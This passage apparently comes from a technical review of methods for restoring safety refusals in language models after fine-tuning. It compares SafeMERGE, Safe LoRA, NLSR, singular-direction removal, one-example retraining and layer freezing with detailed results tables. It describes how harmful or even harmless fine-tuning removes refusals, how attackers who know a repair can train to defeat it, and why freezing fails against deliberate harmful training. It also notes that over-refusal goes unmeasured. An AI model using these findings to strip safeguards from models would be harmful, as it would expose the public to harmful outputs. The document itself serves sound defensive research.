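SafeMERGE uses Safe LoRA's similarity test with the shortcut projector, then blends each flagged adapter with the corresponding adapter from a safety-tuned model:

new update = α × fine-tuned update + (1 − α) × safety update

Djuhera and colleagues make the safety-tuned model by training the aligned checkpoint on harmful prompts with safe answers. This model doesn't depend on the new task, so it can be used to repair many fine-tuned models. The best values of α were around 0.8 for the Llama models and 0.7 for Qwen-2, so a flagged adapter keeps most of its fine-tuning, which makes SafeMERGE the least like restoration of the four methods.

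The table shows results after fine-tuning on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then the share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm4.

| Model | Adapters blended | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28 of 64 | 22.7%, 5.0% | 27.4%, 27.8% | 26.2%, 10.2% | 27.0%, 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 of 64 | 73.8%, 11.3% | 78.2%, 28.3% | 77.9%, 15.1% | 78.5%, 8.8% |
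| Qwen-2-7B | 34 of 56 | 58.4%, 18.2% | 70.1%, 25.3% | 74.4%, 22.3% | 72.9%, 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 of 56 | 54.6%, 14.2% | 77.0%, 22.1% | 78.1%, 19.4% | 78.4%, 10.1% |

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, SafeMERGE lowered unsafe rates from between 12.5% and 26.0% after fine-tuning to between 8.1% and 11.1%. Accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the fine-tuned models'.

On three of the four models in the table, SafeMERGE gave fewer unsafe answers than the aligned checkpoint. Restoring old weights would not normally do that, so the extra improvement presumably comes from the new safety training. Safe LoRA had no such training, so comparing the two isn't quite fair. The main results also leave out over-refusal, which extra safety training can increase.

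Djuhera and colleagues also tried choosing adapters by Euclidean distance, and their result contradicts SPLoRA's. On Llama-3.1-8B, choosing by distance gave 42.1% accuracy and 17.4% unsafe answers, both much worse than choosing by similarity. But that accuracy is more than 30 points below that of both the aligned and the fine-tuned checkpoints. Blending the wrong few adapters with a safety adapter seems unlikely to lower accuracy that much by itself, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

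### Choosing the threshold brings selection back

Scoring adapters from their weights doesn't require generating answers, but choosing the threshold usually does. Hsu and colleagues describe Safe LoRA as data-free, yet they plotted harmfulness against summary quality to find that projecting 11% of adapters balanced the two. When half of the training data were harmful, they projected 34 adapters instead of seven. Someone repairing a model from an unknown source wouldn't know how many to project.

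Published thresholds don't carry over well between models either. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested Safe LoRA at its default threshold of 0.5 and found an attack success rate of 62% on Llama-3.2-3B and 4% on Gemma-3-4B. Djuhera and colleagues recommend 0.6 to 0.8 for SafeMERGE. CSULoRA avoids choosing a threshold for each model, since it used the same two constants for Llama and Gemma.

Trying several thresholds and keeping the best causes the same selection bias as a layer scan. Djuhera and colleagues chose SafeMERGE's threshold and blending weight using GSM8K and DirectHarm4, chose the safety-tuned model by its scores on DirectHarm4 and HEx-PHI, and reported final results on the same test sets. An unsafe rate of 10% on 400 prompts has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of ten equally good settings would look about 2.3 points better than it is.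 This bias is small compared with SafeMERGE's reductions of 12 to 20 points on GSM8K models, but it is almost as large as its 2.7-point lead over Safe LoRA on Llama-2.

Ao and colleagues removed 5, 10, 15 and 20 adapters from Llama-2. The attack success rates were 7.9%, 6.9%, 7.6% and 8.6%, so they removed ten from then on. Removing all the adapters would restore the aligned checkpoint, which has a rate of 5.2%, so the rise after ten may well be noise.

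A ranking from the weights can still make the search much smaller. With 64 adapters, adding them in ranked order leaves 65 sets to consider, from none to all of them, instead of 2⁶⁴. One could measure a handful of these sets and confirm the best on new prompts. This helps only if the ranking is better than chance, which a scan of single matrices could test.

### Projection compared with plain shrinking

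Projection changes an update's direction but also shrinks it, and shrinking alone can restore some refusal. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects on Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. They used a version of Safe LoRA with C = VVᵀ/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value of V, so that projection keeps the strongest alignment direction at full size. They set the threshold to 1, which projected essentially every adapter. As a control, they scaled each original update to the norm of its projected version.

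The table shows refusal rates on 50 AdvBench prompts, with ranges over two or three training seeds. The aligned checkpoint refuses 92% to 96%.

| Repair | Norm left | Ordinary training, all seven matrices | Ordinary training, attention only | Attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0–6% |
| Projection | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% | 92–98% |
| Shrinking to the same norm | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% | 92–98% |
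| Projection onto a random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% | 44–96% |

After ordinary harmful training, projection clearly beat shrinking, so the alignment difference contains useful information about which part of an update to keep. But shrinking alone recovered a large share of the refusals, and it did as well as projection against attackers who had designed their training to defeat a different weight repair. The random subspace is a weaker control because it left at least two and a half times as much of the update in place.

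Projection also removed 83% to 92% of the update's norm to achieve this, which is close to deleting the adapter. With a threshold of 0.5, refusal after ordinary training stayed at 4% or less. The training data were entirely harmful, so there was no useful skill to lose. The experiment therefore can't show whether projection preserves a new skill better than shrinking does. For harmless fine-tuning, a fair test would compare the two methods at equal task retention.

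Lee and colleagues projected every adapter, so their control tests the projection, not the choice of adapters. A test of the choice would compare the flagged set with many random sets of the same size, and none of the four papers does this in its main comparisons.

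## Repairing parts of a layer or retraining briefly

Restoring a whole layer can remove too much of the new skill, as restoring layer 12 did in the invented scan. One option is to restore only part of the layer and hope that the unrestored part holds most of the skill. Another is to keep all the fine-tuned weights and train the model a little longer on refusals.

### Patching single positions in an adapter

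Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *NLSR*, restore scattered positions in a LoRA adapter. They call these positions neurons, although the masks in their formulas pick out single entries of the A and B matrices. Their aligned model is the pretrained Llama-3-8B with a safety-trained adapter, which the later fine-tuning then changes. The repair has four steps:

1. Build a reference model that is safer than the aligned one. Alignment had two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, and the reference continues the second stage in a straight line: reference = aligned + 0.9 × (aligned − supervised version).
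2. Record each matrix's outputs on prompts with safe answers, find the main directions in those outputs, and mark the 20% of positions that matter most for them.
3. Compare the marked positions in the reference and the fine-tuned model, layer by layer, using cosine similarity. A weighted coin toss then decides which layers to repair, and the least similar layers are the most likely to be chosen.
4. In those layers, copy the marked positions from the reference and keep the fine-tuned values everywhere else.

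Yi and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 5% of them harmful. The table shows the share of unsafe answers and the task accuracy for AGNEWS (sorting news stories by topic) and GSM8K (maths problems).

| | AGNEWS: unsafe | AGNEWS: accuracy | GSM8K: unsafe | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 55.7% | 88.8% | 53.2% | 51.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 48.5% | 75.7% | 45.0% | 27.2% |
| NLSR, main results | 19.7% | 87.8% | 15.4% | 55.6% |
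| NLSR, repeated for an ablation | 29.9% | 88.0% | 25.1% | 53.0% |
| NLSR without the safer reference | 44.4% | 86.9% | 41.5% | 54.6% |

Safe LoRA, which edits whole matrices, reduced accuracy by 13 points on one task and 24 on the other, while NLSR barely reduced it. This supports the idea that a smaller repair can preserve the new skill, although Yi and colleagues tested Safe LoRA at only one threshold.

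The last row is the closest to what this report calls restoration, because its patches come from the ordinary aligned weights. These patches lowered the unsafe rate by only 11 or 12 points. Using the safer reference lowered it by another 14 to 16 points, so more than half of the improvement in the ablation came from weights that were not in the aligned checkpoint.

The two middle NLSR rows differ by about 10 points, even though Yi and colleagues report the same settings for both. The gap might arise because NLSR chooses layers partly at random, so two runs can repair different ones. If so, the result of one run doesn't reliably predict the result of the next.

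Unlike the methods that flag whole adapters, NLSR was tested to see whether the choice of positions to patch matters. On a third task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, fine-tuning left 56.6% of answers unsafe. Patching randomly chosen positions reduced this to 46.1%, choosing them with either of two established methods for finding important weights reduced it to about 30%, and NLSR's selection reduced it to 20.4%. The choice of positions therefore matters a good deal, but almost any patch from a safer model helps a little.

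All of these models had some harmful training data. Yi and colleagues don't measure over-refusal, which matters more here than for plain restoration because the reference model refuses nearly all harmful instructions and may refuse some harmless ones too. Its scores on small general benchmarks held up, but those include few questions that look dangerous.

### Letting a gradient choose the weights

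In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) stay closer to restoration because they change weights only by resetting them to their values in the aligned checkpoint. They look for the weights that shift the model's internal response to harmful questions away from the aligned model's.

The method uses 256 harmful prompts to measure a "harmful direction" in the internal states of the aligned and fine-tuned models. It then computes the gradient of the mismatch between the two directions with respect to the fine-tuned weights, which shows whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the mismatch. If moving a weight towards its aligned value would reduce it, the method copies that value back.

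Suppose fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.20 to 0.25. The method resets it to 0.20 if lowering it would reduce the mismatch, and leaves it at 0.25 if raising it further would help. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and the method resets many weights fully and at once, so the combined result can differ from what the gradient predicts.

Copying weights back can also damage the skill learned in fine-tuning, so Yang and colleagues add a rollback step that returns some of the restored weights to their fine-tuned values.

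The method was tested on 125 models, made by fine-tuning five chat models on five tasks with five different mixtures of harmless and harmful data. The average share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.93%.

These averages are weak evidence about harmless fine-tuning because they mostly measure how well repair removes the effects of harmful examples. Harmless fine-tuning may leave a different pattern in the weights. Only 25 of the 125 models were trained entirely on harmless data, and their harmful rate averaged 4.7% before any repair, compared with about 40% for the other 100. In the worst harmless case, training Mistral-7B to write Bash commands raised the rate from 11.7% to 21.3%, but most of the other harmlessly trained models had hardly changed.

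### Pasting in attention heads

A partial repair can also target individual attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer. In an informal experiment on a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original model, all in layers 12 to 19, produced safe answers to 27 of 36 new medical questions. The unrepaired model gave 3 safe answers and the original gave 30.

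The search covered 1,008 units (784 heads and 224 MLP slices). It ranked them by how much the adapter had changed them, tested the top 200 one at a time, discarded those that disturbed answers to science questions, and added the rest greedily. On a multiple-choice measure of safety, the chosen heads moved the model about five times as far as 17 random units did. A similar search on Llama-3.1-8B found 14 units, which raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model.

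This is activation patching, so it changes no weights and needs both models in memory for every answer. Restoring the same heads' weights instead would not work. The experimenter says the adapter changed only the MLP down projections, and if so, the attention weights were already identical in the two models. The heads produced bad outputs because their inputs came from damaged layers below.

The experiment also did not test refusal. It suggests that a harmful side effect of fine-tuning can depend on a small part of the network, but it used one fine-tuned model of each type and a few dozen questions. With three safe example answers in the prompt, which requires no access to the network's internals, the model answered 23 of the 36 questions correctly, but it gave nine unsafe answers, compared with one with the pasted heads.

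### Removing the largest directions of the update

One can also divide an update by direction instead of position. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece measures how much of one pattern, v, is in the input and adds a proportional amount of another pattern, u, to the output. The singular value σ scales the amount added, and the pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's, so the squared norm of the update is the sum of the squared singular values. If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, that sum is 22, and the first two pieces account for 20 of it, or 91%.

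A rank-16 adapter's update to each matrix can be split into at most 16 rank-one pieces. Lee and colleagues removed the largest one, two or four pieces from every matrix the adapter covered, so this repair doesn't require choosing layers. Like restoration, it needs the original weights or the separate adapter file, and it needs safety data only to test the result.

The next table gives refusal rates after the repair. The adapters were on the four attention matrices and were trained for three epochs (passes through the data) on 5 to 100 harmful examples. The ranges include only runs in which this training had removed most refusals.

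| Model | Remove one | Remove two | Remove four | Remove two at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–98% | 76–100% | 94–98% | 0–14% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 94–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–26% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–26% |

Removing two pieces also left over-refusal low. In 12 runs on three of these models, the repaired models refused 0.8% of XSTest's safe prompts on average, compared with 3.5% for the aligned checkpoints. On HarmBench, the refusal rate was 88% before fine-tuning, almost zero after it, and 81% after the repair.

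Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match the removal of random directions and the removal of the two largest pieces for size, which weakens the comparison. Random directions probably carry much less of the update, so the repair may have worked partly by shrinking the update.

The result also depends on ordinary training choices. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing two pieces recovered 0.99 of the aligned model's refusal rate after the training described above. When the adapter covered all seven matrices in each layer instead of four, at the same rank, this fell to 0.74. Training for eight epochs instead of three reduced it further, to 0.35. (Someone who knows about the repair can train a model to defeat it entirely.)

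| Epochs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average norm of the update | 0.202 | 0.323 | 0.465 | 0.614 | 0.697 |
| Share of squared norm in the top two pieces | 50% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Norm left after removing them (estimate) | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Refusal after removing them | 85% | 79% | 71% | 41% | 34% |

Longer training put a slightly larger share of the update into the top two pieces, but the whole update also grew. By the estimate in the fourth row, calculated from the averages in the two rows above it, the part left after removing those pieces was about three times as large after eight epochs as after one. That remainder may be enough to suppress refusal by itself. Harmless fine-tuning for a real task often involves far more than 100 examples, so the long runs are probably the better guide to what a user would see.

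The largest pieces are whatever fine-tuning changed most, which in a useful fine-tune may be the new skill rather than anything specific to safety. Lee and colleagues tested this with nine adapters, each trained on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful. They removed as few pieces as they could to bring refusal back to 80% of the aligned rate. This took one, two or four pieces, depending on the run. As noted earlier, the repaired models kept nearly all of the task gain on one score but only 28% when scored on the answers they wrote themselves. Someone who needs the model to write good summaries or reports can therefore expect to lose much of that gain.

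Removing four pieces restored refusal to between 98% and 100% in all nine cases. The singular values did not predict when removing fewer would be enough, so the practical approach is to try removing one, two and four. This seems worth doing alongside a layer scan whenever the update is available, because it adds only three measurements to the scan's 32. Both repairs should then be held to the same limits on lost accuracy and over-refusal.

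### Retraining on a handful of refusals

The other option doesn't need the weights from before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues took models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning on harmless data and trained them on a few harmful requests paired with refusals. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 10 of these safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

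Retraining changed general ability only slightly in most cases. MMLU scores rose by 0.4 to 2.1 points on the two Llama models with extra refusal training. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, where one fully fine-tuned model lost 10.6 points. The fully fine-tuned models are not ideal test cases, however, because their MMLU scores were already close to guessing. The LoRA models started with much better scores, which retraining changed by about 2 points at most.

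Guo and colleagues don't report over-refusal in their main results. They fine-tuned on general instruction-following data, so there was no separate new skill whose retention they could measure.

### Repair with a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), a different team from SLDR's, reduced the training set to one example in *Safety at One Shot*. The example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a two-sentence refusal. They trained on it for 10 epochs, which took a minute or two on a GPU.

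To find the example, they started with 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and the refusals that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave to them. They then looked for the example that would minimise

distance from the aligned model on harmful prompts + distance from the fine-tuned model on task prompts

after the model had trained on it. Both distances are KL divergences between the models' output probabilities, and the full formula has a further term that keeps the selection stable. The search therefore used the aligned model, but someone who simply reuses the published example doesn't need it.

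The next table shows attack success on three models fine-tuned on SAMSum, a set of harmless dialogues with summaries.

| Model | Aligned | Fine-tuned | After one example | Summary score, fine-tuned | Summary score, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 73.9 | 73.6 |

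Models fine-tuned on GSM8K or on writing database queries gave similar results, and no task score fell by more than 0.3 points. This trade-off is better than any partial restoration achieved, and it was measured on harmless fine-tuning, the case most users face.

All three models ended up safer than their aligned checkpoints, so the new training, like SafeMERGE, did more than restore what was lost. The extra refusals could include refusals of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues' main results don't include a test of over-refusal, but another of their experiments suggests that one is needed. They multiplied the weight change suggested by the safety example by an adjustable factor and added it directly to the model. Attack success dropped sharply once the factor passed 0.8, but above 1.2 the task score fell because the model had begun to over-refuse, so the useful range was fairly narrow.

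One example is enough, apparently because different refusals push the weights in much the same way, so the model learns little more from the tenth than from the first. Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient from a single general refusal with the average gradient over the whole safety set. Their main directions overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. They also found that adding more safety examples noticeably reduced task performance and did little for safety. The overlap was high in every layer, which gives no reason to limit this kind of retraining to particular layers.

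The success of a single example also fits Guo and colleagues' view that the damaged model still recognises harm. One example couldn't teach a model what is harmful in 11 categories, but it might reconnect the model's existing knowledge of harm to refusal.

### The choice of example

The content of the example still matters. Zhang and colleagues took a Llama-2-7B-Chat model trained on 100 harmful examples and repaired it with one refusal from each category in turn.

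| Subject of the single refusal | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|
| No repair | 95.2% |
| Three general requests | 0.0–0.3% |
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud, physical harm or child abuse | 3.0–3.3% |
| Political campaigning | 5.8% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Hate speech or economic harm | 12.4% |
| Personal financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

Every example removed most of the harmful answers, including those on subjects it didn't mention, but with a poorly chosen one the model still answered about one harmful request in six. The selected "general" request is about computer security, so it's hard to tell in advance which examples will count as general. Someone using this repair should try several examples and check the results for each category, because an average can hide a type of request that the model still answers.

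Retraining can fall short of restoration mainly because it may not recover kinds of refusal that are missing from the retraining data. For example, a bank's chatbot may have learned during alignment to decline certain questions about clients' accounts. If fine-tuning weakened that behaviour, restoring the right layer could bring it back even if nobody thought to test for it. Retraining on a request about system security would bring it back only if both kinds of refusal use the same pathway through the network, and the figures for financial advice suggest that they may share it only in part.

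### Training an adapter on two layers

SLDR lies between the two approaches. It selects two layers with its scaling probe, then trains a repair adapter on them. Its routing is meant to send only malicious prompts through the adapter and ordinary requests through the unmodified fine-tuned model. SLDR lowered the average harmful score from 11.54% to 0.08%.

Routing is an attractive way to protect the new skill because ordinary prompts bypass the repair, whereas a restored layer processes every prompt. But the router can misclassify prompts. A malicious prompt classified as ordinary reaches the damaged model without any repair, and the system may refuse a harmless prompt classified as malicious.

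In the earlier comparisons, SLDR worked almost as well on other layers, so its success on a particular layer is poor evidence that fine-tuning damaged that layer or that restoring it would help.

### Choosing between the repairs

| Repair | Aligned weights | Safety data | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a layer | Needed | Only for testing | No |
| NLSR | Needed, with an earlier stage of alignment | Prompts with safe answers | No |
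| Gradient-guided restoration | Needed | 256 harmful prompts | No, but it calculates gradients |
| Removing singular directions | Needed, unless the adapter is separate | Only for testing | No |
| Retraining | Not needed | 1 to 50 prompts with refusals | Yes |

Retraining is the obvious choice for someone who has a merged model and no copy of the checkpoint it came from. It is also the only one of these repairs available to customers who fine-tune a model on a company's servers without access to its weights. Zhang and colleagues repaired OpenAI's GPT-4.1 this way. They had to use 10 examples, the minimum the service accepts, and attack success fell from 12.4% to zero.

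Restoring a layer makes more sense when the aligned weights are available and the alignment covered more than a few examples can represent. It can also be undone exactly, and every value in the restored model comes from one of the two checkpoints. If restoring the best layer recovers enough refusal but loses too much of the new skill, gradient-guided restoration within that layer is a reasonable next step. Yang and colleagues' procedure wasn't designed for a single layer, but nothing in the basic idea prevents using it on one.

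Zhang and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of restoring old weights and retraining. They tried both repairs on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned to write database queries. In their table, they list Yang and colleagues' method as DirectionAlign.

| | Attack success | Query score | MMLU | Extra GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.0% | 14.9 | 45.8% | |
| Fine-tuned | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8% | |
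| Gradient-guided restoration | 2.1% | 96.8 | 44.9% | 80 minutes |
| One safety example | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.8% | about 1 minute |

Restoration did well, with a recovery fraction of 0.86 and a task retention of 0.97, but retraining did better on every reported measure and took far less time. One method's inventors ran this comparison, and people usually know best how to get good results from their own method. The comparison also covers only one model and omits over-refusal, the measure on which retraining seems most likely to do worse. Even so, anyone proposing a more elaborate repair should have to show that it works better than a minute of training on one refusal.

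Zhang and colleagues didn't include NLSR, restoring a whole layer or removing singular directions in their comparison. Yi and colleagues compared NLSR with Safe LoRA and several defences that act during training, but not with restoring whole layers. Lee and colleagues didn't compare their removal of singular directions with retraining. The success rates these groups report can't be compared directly, because some of the models had trained on harmless data and others only on harmful requests.

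A useful experiment would take several models fine-tuned on harmless data and test three kinds of repair on each: restoring the best single layer, removing singular directions (one, two and four), and retraining on one safety example. It would compare refusal at equal task retention, and also measure over-refusal and refusal in some categories of harm that the safety example doesn't mention. For a 32-layer model, nearly all of the compute would go to scanning the layers to find the best one.

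## Restoration and layer freezing against deliberate harmful fine-tuning

Harmful examples in the training data make lost refusals harder to repair, especially if someone put them there on purpose. It helps to separate three situations:

- Harmless fine-tuning: the data contain nothing harmful, and refusal weakens as a side effect of learning the task.
- Accidental contamination: a customer's data include a few harmful examples that nobody noticed.
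- Deliberate removal: someone chooses the data and the amount of training in order to get rid of refusal.

After harmless fine-tuning or accidental contamination, the model usually has a new skill worth keeping, so there is a reason to restore one layer instead of all of them. A model trained only to remove refusal has no such skill, so a provider who finds out can delete the adapter. Restoration becomes relevant to deliberate attacks when a customer of a fine-tuning service hides harmful examples among data for a real task.

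Restoring layers offers no protection once an attacker has the weights on their own computer, because nobody can make the attacker do it. Developers must instead build in protection before release. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences of this kind on four models at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, three epochs of harmful training left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the defences only delayed the loss of safety, though one kept harmfulness low throughout on one model. Some attacks also damaged general ability.

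Harmless and harmful training may both break the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on harmful examples still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones internally. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that after harmless reasoning training, a probe for harmful requests still scored 0.98, but a probe for the model's decision to refuse or comply no longer worked. This gives some reason to hope that a repair for one kind of damage will help with the other, but it doesn't show that the same layers are involved.

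### Freezing layers before training

Restoration removes a layer's update after fine-tuning, while layer freezing prevents the layer from changing during fine-tuning. Both leave the chosen layers with exactly the weights they had in the aligned model.

Li and colleagues froze the safety layers they had located by comparing internal states and scaling weights, and trained four models on 1,000 ordinary examples. In separate runs, they used 3,000 examples, half of them backdoor data, which pair a trigger with compliant answers but contain nothing openly harmful. The table shows the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that each model answered.

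| Model | Before | Ordinary data, no freezing | Ordinary data, freezing | Backdoor data, no freezing | Backdoor data, freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 52.5% | 8.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 60.6% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 48.1% | 5.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 81.0% | 9.0% |

Freezing prevented most of the damage. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on ordinary data raised the harmful rate by about 4 points with freezing and 39 points without it. Scores on the new task were similar in both cases.

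The choice of layers mattered too. When Li and colleagues froze layers 13 to 31 of Llama-3-8B instead of layers 6 to 12, the model answered 37.3% of the harmful requests after ordinary training, even though they had frozen 19 layers instead of seven. When they froze layers 0 to 5, it answered 59.4%, more than with no freezing at all. This is encouraging for restoration after harmless fine-tuning because it suggests that much of the damage depends on changes to particular layers.

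Li and colleagues also mixed 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones. On Llama-2-7B, freezing reduced the harmful rate from 26.0% to 7.9% with 50 harmful examples, from 53.7% to 25.6% with 100, and only from 93.5% to 68.3% with 200. Phi-3-mini showed the same pattern. They intended the method for a milder setting, in which a provider's filters block openly malicious data and an attacker doesn't know which layers the provider has frozen.

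### The test on six checkpoints

Lee and colleagues tested a harder case, in which all 100 training examples were harmful. They froze every layer up to the transition depth, where patching in the aligned model's state had restored refusal, and trained only the layers above it. The table gives ranges over three training runs.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal before training | Refusal after training with freezing | Unsafe answers, no freezing | Unsafe answers, freezing |
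|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

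Freezing didn't preserve refusal in any of the six models. Llama-3.1-8B refused almost nothing after fine-tuning, even though 18 of its 32 layers still had their aligned weights. Full fine-tuning with the same layers frozen gave the same result. Freezing the layers that Li and colleagues published for their four models left refusal between 0% and 19%.

Lee and colleagues describe an attacker who knows which layers are frozen, but the training needed no special method to get around them. Ordinary training changes whichever weights are not frozen, so hiding which layers were frozen would probably not have helped.

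They also say that Li and colleagues tested freezing on backdoor or ordinary data, but this omits the tests on mixtures that included harmful examples. In those tests, the protection had already weakened as the share of harmful examples grew, so the two groups' results conflict less than they seem to.

Freezing lowered the unsafe rate in all six models, while freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no effect in most of them. Across the six models, the share of answers that were safe but matched no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%. Of these 535 answers, about two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning and only one was garbled. The drop in harmful answers benefits the public, although it was small on Llama, where about nine in ten answers were still unsafe.

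### Where the damage moves

Freezing also changed the depth at which patching could bring refusal back. On Llama-3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues repeated the training with more and more layers frozen:

| Frozen layers | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29 or later |
| 0–27 | 30 or later |

Some of this movement is unavoidable because the fine-tuned and aligned models are identical up to the last frozen layer, so patching those layers changes nothing. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the transition could not have come before layer 18, but it came at layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved well beyond the frozen layers.

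A test in the opposite direction supports this. When Lee and colleagues copied the restricted model's state at layer 28 into the aligned Llama model, refusal fell from at least 93% to zero. Copying in a state from a harmlessly fine-tuned model instead reduced refusal to between 78% and 85%.

In the other five models, the transition came two to nine layers above the boundary, usually no more than four. Those positions are closer to what the freeze alone would force, so only the Llama result is strong evidence that damage relocates.

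Still, training can remove refusal by changing very different parts of a network. When only the first four layers could change, refusal fell to 32% or less in all six models. When only the last four could change, most refusals disappeared in five of the models, but refusal remained at 57% to 69% in OLMo-2-13B.

### Reusing a list of layers

These results suggest that layers chosen by scanning one fine-tuned model may not be the right ones to restore in later models. Suppose restoring layers 12 to 15 works well in one fine-tuned Llama model. If the next customer trains only the layers above 17, layers 12 to 15 still have their aligned weights, so restoring them changes nothing and the recovery fraction is exactly zero.

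Even when fine-tuning can change every layer, the right layers to restore may differ between models. The transition depth in Llama was deeper after 100 harmful examples than after five, and other training data might move it again. A list of layers from an earlier scan is a reasonable place to start, but the repair needs testing on each new model. Checking which layers the update changed takes seconds and would catch the most obvious failures. If restoring the listed layers then recovers too little refusal, the model needs a new scan.

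### Freezing can fail where restoration works

The failure of freezing is only indirect evidence about whether restoration would fail. A provider has to choose which layers to freeze before training, and fine-tuning can then remove refusal by changing the other layers. Someone restoring layers can choose them after training, when the weights have stopped changing, and can scan each model separately.

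The Llama results suggest that this difference matters a lot. In the models that Lee and colleagues trained without freezing, patching in the aligned model's state after layer 18 raised refusal from almost zero to between 90% and 93%. The patch replaces the full state, so it should give the same answers as restoring layers 0 to 18 together. But freezing layers 0 to 17 during the same kind of training left refusal at 0% to 1%.

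In both cases, roughly the lower half of the network has its aligned weights, and harmful training has changed the upper half. When the lower layers were frozen during training, the upper layers learned to remove refusal by themselves, whereas upper layers trained together with the lower ones removed refusal only in combination with the lower layers' changes.

Nobody has checked this by restoring the weights. Doing so would mean restoring more than half the network, so this doesn't show that restoring a single layer would be enough.

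### A few harmful examples by accident

Freezing works much better against accidental contamination than against deliberate harmful fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, most of them harmless, with and without layers 0 to 17 frozen. The aligned checkpoint refused 92% to 96% of harmful prompts.

| Harmful examples out of 100 | Refusal, no freezing | Refusal, freezing | Unsafe answers, no freezing | Unsafe answers, freezing |
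|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10% | 74–92% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15 | 0–2% | 8–14% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35 | 0–2% | 0–4% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

With five harmful examples, freezing preserved most refusals. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model left refusal at 2% to 6%, so the choice of layers mattered here. The model also still learned the task, with its loss on reference answers falling from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 without freezing. But a model's own answers can get worse without this loss showing it, as happened when Lee and colleagues removed singular directions.

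The table doesn't show that 5% contamination is safe in general, since 5% of a 10,000-example dataset would be 500 harmful examples. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama on harmful examples alone, freezing worked with ten examples but failed with 25, which suggests that the number of harmful examples matters as well as their share. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, freezing prevented much of the damage from 50 or 100 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. Diluting the harmful data probably helps, though the two groups also used different models and training settings.

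A provider who controls the training can use adaptive regularisation instead of choosing layers to restore or freeze. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) tests this method, which adjusts during training how strongly the model is held to its earlier behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to over 96% in five models, while adaptive regularisation kept the rate close to its original level.

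### Repairs and attackers who adapt

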